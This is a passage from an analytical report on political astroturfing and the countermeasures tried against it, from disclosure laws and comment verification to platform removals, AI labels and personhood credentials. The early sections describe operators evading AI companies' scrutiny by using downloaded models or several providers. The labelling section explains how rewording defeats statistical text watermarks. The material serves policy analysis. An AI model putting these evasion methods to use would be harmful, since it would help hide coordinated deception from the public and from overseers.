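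Companies that host language models can often see much more of a campaign than its published text. A customer who asks for 50 comments by invented residents has to describe the residents and their message. If the customer uploads a progress report for a client, the company may learn which accounts the campaign runs and what it claims to have achieved. OpenAI found such reports in the Chinese data-centre campaign and the Russian operation it called Dark Clark. In earlier cases, investigators needed a leak, a seized computer or a subpoena to obtain similar documents.

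This evidence becomes public only if the AI company looks for it and chooses to publish it, and outsiders usually can't check the prompts. If an operator splits the work among several providers, each sees only part of the campaign. Clients can also keep their identity out of the prompts.

An operator can avoid this scrutiny by running a downloaded model on their own computers, so that no prompt or report reaches an AI company. Most sponsors can afford the hardware. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote their test campaigns with a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In their simulation, one graphics processor could produce three months of posts for 100 channels in about 29 hours.

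Additional training can also happen out of sight. Dawkins and colleagues retrained OpenAI's models through the company's service, where staff could have noticed a propagandist's training examples. They retrained Meta's downloadable Llama models in a rented computing environment, without involving Meta. The prompts and training data then exist only on machines the operator controls, and outsiders can see them only through a leak, a search or a mistake, such as the one that let readers of Acutus download part of its editing software.

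## Which countermeasures worked

Exposing astroturfing through leaks, searches and operators' mistakes depends on luck, so governments, platforms and AI companies have also tried to obstruct it directly. Nobody has shown that any of their measures reduced the total amount of astroturfing, because nobody knows how much there was before. The evidence from individual cases is better, and it favours asking supposed senders whether they wrote the messages and forcing contractors and sponsors to hand over their records. Both methods work as well against fluent messages as against clumsy ones.

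| Measure | What it acts on | Usual way round it | Does it depend on crude text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor disclosure | Who pays | Pay through a group with a harmless name | No |
| Penalties for contractors | Forged consent | Hire another contractor and ask no questions | No, if investigators can get records |
| Checks on commenters | Identity or consent | Invent people with working email addresses, or recruit real ones | No |
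| Weighing arguments | The value of volume | Send many different arguments | Partly, because copies are easy to group |
| Platform removals | Accounts and their audiences | Open new accounts | Partly |
| Bot and AI labels | Whether a machine is speaking | Leave the label off, or reword the text | Partly, because rewording can erase a hidden mark |
| Advance warnings | Readers' trust | Change the argument | No, but the argument must be predictable |
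| Bans by AI companies | Access to hosted models | Use another company or a downloaded model | No |
| Proof of personhood | Accounts per person | Rent credentials | No |

### Making sponsors name themselves

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. Hill and Knowlton registered in 1990, yet few people who saw Nayirah's testimony knew that the firm was working for Kuwait. A register helps reporters who check it, but registration alone doesn't inform the audience. Front groups did lose credibility in Pfau's experiment, but everyone in it read the news story that named the sponsor.

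Operators who want to stay hidden don't register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, but prosecutors can then charge them for failing to do so. Failure to register was part of the case against the Internet Research Agency. In February 2025, however, US Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. A firm that secretly does public relations for a foreign government therefore now faces less risk of prosecution.

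American companies face weaker federal rules. Lobbyists who contact officials for a client must register, but firms hired to get the public to contact officials generally don't have to. In January 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to drop a proposal that would have made the larger firms report this work. Dozens of states have their own rules, and Washington State's dates from the 1970s. There is little evidence on whether astroturfing is rarer in those states.

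Such rules can also miss the real sponsor. If Brightcup, the hypothetical cup manufacturer, funds Keep Coffee Affordable and the group registers as the client, the public learns only the name of the front group. A useful law has to require disclosure of at least the client's own funders. If the law's spending threshold is too low, a few neighbours who pay for some printing will have to fill in forms designed for companies.

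After the Entergy affair, New Orleans adopted a simpler kind of disclosure by asking speakers on their comment cards whether anyone was paying them. A paid actor can lie on the card, but that leaves a false written statement for an investigator to find.

### The European rules on political advertising

The European Union went further with a regulation on political advertising that has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Platforms must label political advertisements, archive them, and publish information on spending and targeting. In response, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU. EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation, quotes Meta's complaint of "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties".

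Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 tested that refusal. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by a civil liberties group, draws on reporting by Hungarian news outlets and the research institute Political Capital. It describes several ways round the ban:

- A group linked to the pro-government influencer network Megafon ran 183 political advertisements on Meta's services, at a cost of at least €200,000. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached a large audience. The group resubmitted advertisements with small changes after Meta removed them.
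- Pages that looked like local news or civic groups promoted the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, in his constituency, Pest 5. Together with his official page, they launched hundreds of advertisements.
- Two pages in the same constituency used opposition-style branding and AI-generated videos to promote small parties' candidates against the main challenger. The parties denied any connection.
- A profile in the name "Spingler Károly", with a Russian businessman's photograph, appeared on 30 March. Within days it had spent about €5,000 on at least 34 advertisements.

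Liberties reports that at least 6.8 million users saw the last set of advertisements before Meta removed many of them. Hungary has about 9.5 million people, so that figure probably adds up the audiences of separate advertisements and counts many people more than once. Even so, the advertisements drew a great deal of attention for €5,000, under a false identity that was only days old.

Meta usually removed individual advertisements but left the pages that had placed them free to try again. Hungary also had no working national authority to enforce the regulation against sponsors. The case is therefore a poor test of the labelled advertising with named sponsors that the EU intended, though a better test of a weakly enforced platform ban.

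Liberties concludes that the bans moved paid influence into less transparent channels and did not reduce attempts to influence voters. The examples amply support the claim that paid influence moved, but it is harder to establish that attempts did not fall, because nobody has a full count of undeclared advertising before or after the change. Evidence on YouTube is especially thin because Google removes rule-breaking advertisements from its public archive, so researchers can't see what they contained.

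Honest campaigners lost a way to reach voters. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that mainstream parties had relied on paid advertising more than the far right, which benefits from algorithms that promote divisive posts. The group, which campaigns for transparent political advertising, still wants rules but thinks these gave the far right an advantage. The rules will be tested again in 2027, when France, Spain, Italy and Poland all vote. Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* reports researchers' fears that foreign actors could exploit gaps in the rules.

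### Penalties for contractors

New York's case against the net neutrality contractors is the clearest success of any countermeasure, at least as an investigation. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier argued in 2021 that the scheme came to light because it was relatively crude. The repeated text did draw attention early, but investigators proved the fraud with subpoenaed records, which would have existed no matter how well a computer had written the comments.

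The penalties look too small to deter forgery. Fluent paid about 77 cents for each response it had fabricated, and another firm paid two cents. If a contractor earned 30 cents for each forged name and expected investigators to catch one forgery scheme in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $3 a name to make forging unprofitable on average.

A penalty on a contractor also affects the sponsor only by raising the contractor's price. If the contractor expects to pay a $20,000 penalty on one job in ten, it can add $2,000 to each bill and carry on. The broadband companies paid no penalty, and Entergy's fine was much smaller than the profit it expected from its plant.

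Since the settlements, officials in places including southern California, the Bay Area and North Carolina have continued to receive disputed comments. Ohio regulators have done little about comments submitted in the names of people who never authorised them or don't seem to exist, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). Nobody has measured whether the New York cases made such comments rarer, or whether the firms that settled have kept their promises.

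### Checking that commenters exist and agreed

Asking people whether they sent a message has exposed forgeries since before language models existed, and it takes few calls. Of the 58 letters that Bonner and Associates collected about the 2009 climate bill, 14 were false or doubtful. Someone who reached ten randomly chosen signatories would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 14. A sponsor could make such a check a condition of payment.

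Checking senders by email is cheaper but less reliable. When southern California's air regulator contacted 172 supposed senders, only five replied. An agency could instead email each commenter a link when their comment arrives and count only the people who click it. This would probably have disrupted LCX's campaign in 2017, because the stolen records contained real people's email addresses and the links would have gone to those people. It would not stop a forger who invented people and controlled their inboxes.

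Every extra step also loses real commenters. If 12,000 of 20,000 comments are genuine and 60% of their senders click the confirmation link, the agency removes the forgeries but also loses comments from 4,800 residents, who are more likely than average to be busy or wary of links.

Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the air regulator is considering human verification for every submission. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley academic who runs an engagement company, suggests asking for a postcode or asking about the person's stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle. He also suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. Kelly Hickler, a planner, prefers light checks because people who fear a data leak may not comment. Honest people can easily give a postcode, but so can a forger with a stolen address list.

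California has now legislated. Its governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. The law makes three main changes:

1. AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking.
2. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.
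3. Agencies may use certain tools to check whether AI is present.

People may still use AI for their own comments and requests, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law should take effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how it works.

The text of SB 1159 suggests some problems. Its ban covers only forgery that uses AI, so other laws would have to deal with a contractor that attached a prewritten letter to stolen names, as LCX did. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own. The checking tools come from California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI developers to help people identify their models' output. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written while the bill was in progress, describes those tools as covering audio,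 images and video, whereas public comments are mostly text.

According to the same analysis, the bill's effect was "not entirely clear", since no agency treated AI as a person anyway. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that people may speak at local meetings under an alias, and that officials would have to pry into commenters' identities to tell who was human. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and access to records, feared that an agency could ignore somebody by calling them an AI. It also pointed out that AI tools are useful to reporters and researchers when they send the same records request to many agencies. The final wording protects people's own use of AI but leaves an official to decide what counts as an ordinary volume.

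### Weighing arguments instead of counting messages

Officials could avoid much of this checking if they ignored the number of messages. If an agency answers each argument once, a second copy adds nothing, whoever sent it. Honest speakers would lose little, although people with no new argument could no longer show how many of them care. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended letting people have comments falsely sent in their names removed or made anonymous.

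The record does not show how well this works, because officials' real reasons are hard to observe. In 2015 the FCC decided against the side that claimed more comments, and in 2017 it decided against most of the individually written comments. Both votes followed party lines. Elected officials also have a legitimate reason to care about numbers, since they want to know what their constituents think.

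Language models create a different difficulty because they can supply different arguments as well as copies of the same one. In Britain, a service called Objector scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection by their likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. Hannah and Paul George built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a local development. Its users may be entirely sincere, so this isn't astroturfing. But a sponsor could use the same technique to send officials hundreds of distinct objections, and someone would have to read and perhaps answer each one. Officials can use AI to group the objections, but they would still have to judge whether each one is sound.

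### Platform removals and the loss of monitoring

When a platform removes an account, the operator loses its audience, which is often worth more than the account itself. Twitter's suspensions cut the number of active Internet Research Agency accounts by about two-thirds. People associated with the agency returned in 2020 with Peace Data, which posed as an independent news site and hired freelance journalists who did not know who was behind it. Facebook removed Peace Data's 13 accounts and two pages that September, when they had about 14,000 followers. By comparison, the agency's earlier material may have reached 126 million Facebook users.

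Those figures measure different things, and Facebook caught the second operation much sooner after it began. Still, they fit the idea that removals make operators start again with a smaller audience. Removals do much less against accounts that never had an audience, because a replacement sockpuppet costs cents to verify and a comment in a neighbourhood group can influence readers before anyone removes it.

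Platforms can remove astroturfing accounts even when their text isn't crude, if they look at devices, payments and internet addresses. Relying on patterns in posts risks silencing real people who happen to post alike. In Hungary, Meta had the safer option of acting against pages whose advertisements it had already removed many times, but it seems to have used this option too little.

Facebook found Peace Data through a tip from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and that source of information has since shrunk. The US government dismantled much of its monitoring in 2025:

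| Month | Change |
|---|---|
| February | The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. |
| February | The federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation. |
| April | The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. |
| August | The director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere. |

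Administration officials said that such offices had duplicated other work or helped to censor Americans. But an intelligence service can sometimes see a foreign agency's payroll or intercept its messages, which a platform can't do. Nobody has measured how many operations have gone unnoticed without these offices.

Outside researchers have also lost data. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company stopped publishing collections of posts from the operations it removed. Those collections had made much of the research on coordination possible. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and replaced it with one that fewer people can use. But in November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account is based. This can help expose a foreign operator who poses as a local, as it did with one of the Iranian operation's invented journalists, but the location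 shown can be wrong if the operator uses software to disguise it.

### Labels for bots and AI-written text

California's bot law, which has applied since July 2019, defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person" (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). It prohibits using a bot without disclosing it if the operator intends to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election.

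The law would not cover most of the campaigns in the historical record. In politics it applies only to automated accounts used to influence elections, while many past campaigns targeted zoning decisions or agency rules, and people ran most of the known fake accounts themselves. According to the National Law Review, the law also applies only to sites with at least ten million American visitors or users a month, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. There is no evidence that it has deterred anyone.

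AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have required every bot that could pass for a human to identify itself and to answer truthfully if asked. Amendments added civil penalties but exempted bots with human oversight (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). An operator who glanced at each post might have claimed that exemption. The bill stalled in committee that August (LegiScan, *AB 410*, 2025).

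The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring all bots to identify themselves would violate the constitutional right to free speech, because the rule would apply to harmless bots as well as deceptive ones. The committee's staff replied that courts often uphold disclosure rules, which leave the speaker free to say anything else. They acknowledged that a bot closely tuned to one person's views might raise a harder question.

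The EU's AI Act relies more heavily on labels. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the current timetable:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell people that they are AI. Professional users must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. New systems must put machine-readable marks in what they generate. |
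| 2 December 2026 | Systems that were already on the market must add the marks too. |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The exemption for purely personal use does not cover a public affairs firm's work. The text label is also not required if someone has reviewed the substance of the text or exercised editorial control over it. A spelling check does not count, and the 44 seconds that *The Wire by Acutus* typically spent on corrections probably would not either. But an operator who reads each comment properly could lawfully omit the label, and one who is already hiding a sponsor is unlikely to add it.

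Machine-readable marks don't depend on the operator's honesty, but rewording can make them undetectable in short text. In one common design, the model divides possible next words into two halves according to a secret rule and favours one half. Ordinary writing uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If marked text uses it 75% of the time, a 40-word comment contains 30 favoured words instead of the expected 20, which is 3.2 standard deviations too many. If another program then replaces half of the words, the count falls to about 25, only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and a test that allows one false alarm in 100 would miss it. A 200-word letter reworded in the same way would still be detectable, at 3.5 standard deviations.

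An operator who runs a downloaded model can often turn off its watermark. The people most likely to submit text with the watermark intact are those with nothing to hide, such as a resident who pastes in a letter that a chatbot helped write. An official who treated the watermark as a sign of fakery would penalise that resident and miss the operator.

### Warning people in advance

Inoculation is meant to protect readers without the need to identify fake accounts. A warning can rebut the same argument the reader is about to see, which researchers call "refutational-same", or a different one, in the hope that the reader's caution will carry over.

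Zerback and colleagues tested three kinds of warning against pro-Russian comments. Only the warning that addressed the exact argument in the comments protected people's opinions, and the protection did not last. Zerback and Töpfl found the same when they measured how readers judged public opinion. Because the two studies have similar designs, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. Zerback and colleagues recommend repeated, issue-specific warnings instead of a single general lesson.

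Other research is more encouraging about general warnings. In Pfau's experiment, students who had read a warning about front groups lost less than half as much support for government action as those who had not. *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks* (Boman, 2021) tested warnings with 965 people and found that those explaining astroturfing and its motives, in language that left readers free to decide, helped protect the organisation under attack. Boman also cites a review of 41 inoculation studies that found no difference in effectiveness between rebuttals that matched the arguments in the later attack and those that did not.

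The results may disagree because readers can recognise a front group more easily than a forged comment. A front group has a name and a press release, so a warning gives readers something to watch for, while a forged comment looks like any other. If that explains the disagreement, the Zerback results are the better guide to sockpuppets. They are also discouraging, because whoever issues the warning has to know the argument in advance, and a sponsor with a language model can produce a new one in seconds.

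Warnings work best where the arguments are few and predictable, as in a referendum campaign. They may also make readers more suspicious of genuine comments, and repeating them would add to that suspicion.

### Bans by AI companies

An AI company can ban a propagandist long before a platform notices the posts, but the evidence that bans stop operations is weak. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, and in 2025 it had to ban more of the operation's accounts. Musser's cost model explains why bans may not stop a large operation, which can open a new account or download a model for very little money.

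The bans have been more useful as a source of evidence. OpenAI's reports on the Russian and Iranian "false front" operations named websites and invented authors, which editors and platforms could check. Bans can provide this evidence even when the text isn't crude, but not once an operator switches to running a model on a private machine.

Searching for propagandists reduces honest users' privacy because a company has to examine what its customers write about politics. The company may also mistake a campaign volunteer or an exiled activist for a propagandist. Public reports don't identify the accounts that companies banned by mistake, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

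### Proof of personhood

If text no longer shows whether a person is speaking, a website could ask for separate proof. In 2024 a group of researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations set out a design for "personhood credentials":

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential.
2. The person's phone stores a secret key.
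3. When the person visits a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid key without revealing which one. It also generates a pseudonym that is always the same on that site and different on every other.
4. The site allows one account, or one comment, for each pseudonym.

The site doesn't receive the person's name, and two sites can't compare records to track someone across them. The best-known existing scheme, World, scans people's irises to stop anyone from registering twice. Regulators in several countries have restricted it over how it collects this data.

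Credentials would make it expensive to post fake comments in large numbers. If people rented theirs out for $1 a comment, the 8.5 million fake comments that the broadband industry paid for would have cost $8.5 million, about twice what it spent. But Brightcup could rent 40 for $40, so the expense would barely deter a small campaign before a city council. Credentials also do nothing about real people who speak for a hidden sponsor, such as Entergy's actors, who would all have qualified for them.

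No evidence yet shows whether credentials reduce astroturfing, because no large agency or social network requires them for political comment. Requiring credentials could exclude people without documents, and a hostile government that issued them could deny them to critics. Using several issuers would reduce that danger but let some people collect more than one credential.

### The case for anonymity

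Any rule that makes speakers identify themselves also affects people with good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them herself and signed some "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law violated her freedom of speech.

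The majority described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and pointed out that Ohio could punish fraud directly. The case is especially relevant because the signature made one woman sound like a group. A strict ban on exaggerating one's support would have applied to her, although she had no hidden sponsor and used no one else's name.

The danger is greater where the government is the threat. A dissident who has to prove their identity before posting may go to prison if the records leak or the police demand them. Governments can turn even sponsor disclosure against their critics. Since 2012 Russia has used its "foreign agent" law, which it presented as a transparency measure, to stigmatise human rights groups and independent media. Courts in democracies have also recognised that donors can face harassment. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down California's demand that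 charities give the state the names of their major donors.

These objections are persuasive against making everyone who comments give a real name, but much weaker against requiring disclosure by large sponsors. The *McIntyre* majority itself distinguished an individual pamphleteer from lobbyists, whose undisclosed work can create an appearance of corruption. In 2010, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election spending in *Citizens United*, which also freed companies to spend without limit. A law can require Brightcup to say that it paid for a campaign without requiring the café owners who signed its letter to disclose anything.

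Sponsors will try to stay below any threshold, and cheap AI makes that easier. A $10,000 threshold would have covered Entergy's paid crowd and Bonner's contract but not McIntyre. But a threshold based only on spending would miss a sponsor who used software for nearly all of the work. Lawmakers could also cover anyone who organises or uploads more than, say, 1,000 messages in other people's names. A union that already campaigns openly could comply with one line on its website, and a resident who writes a single letter under an alias would have nothing to file.
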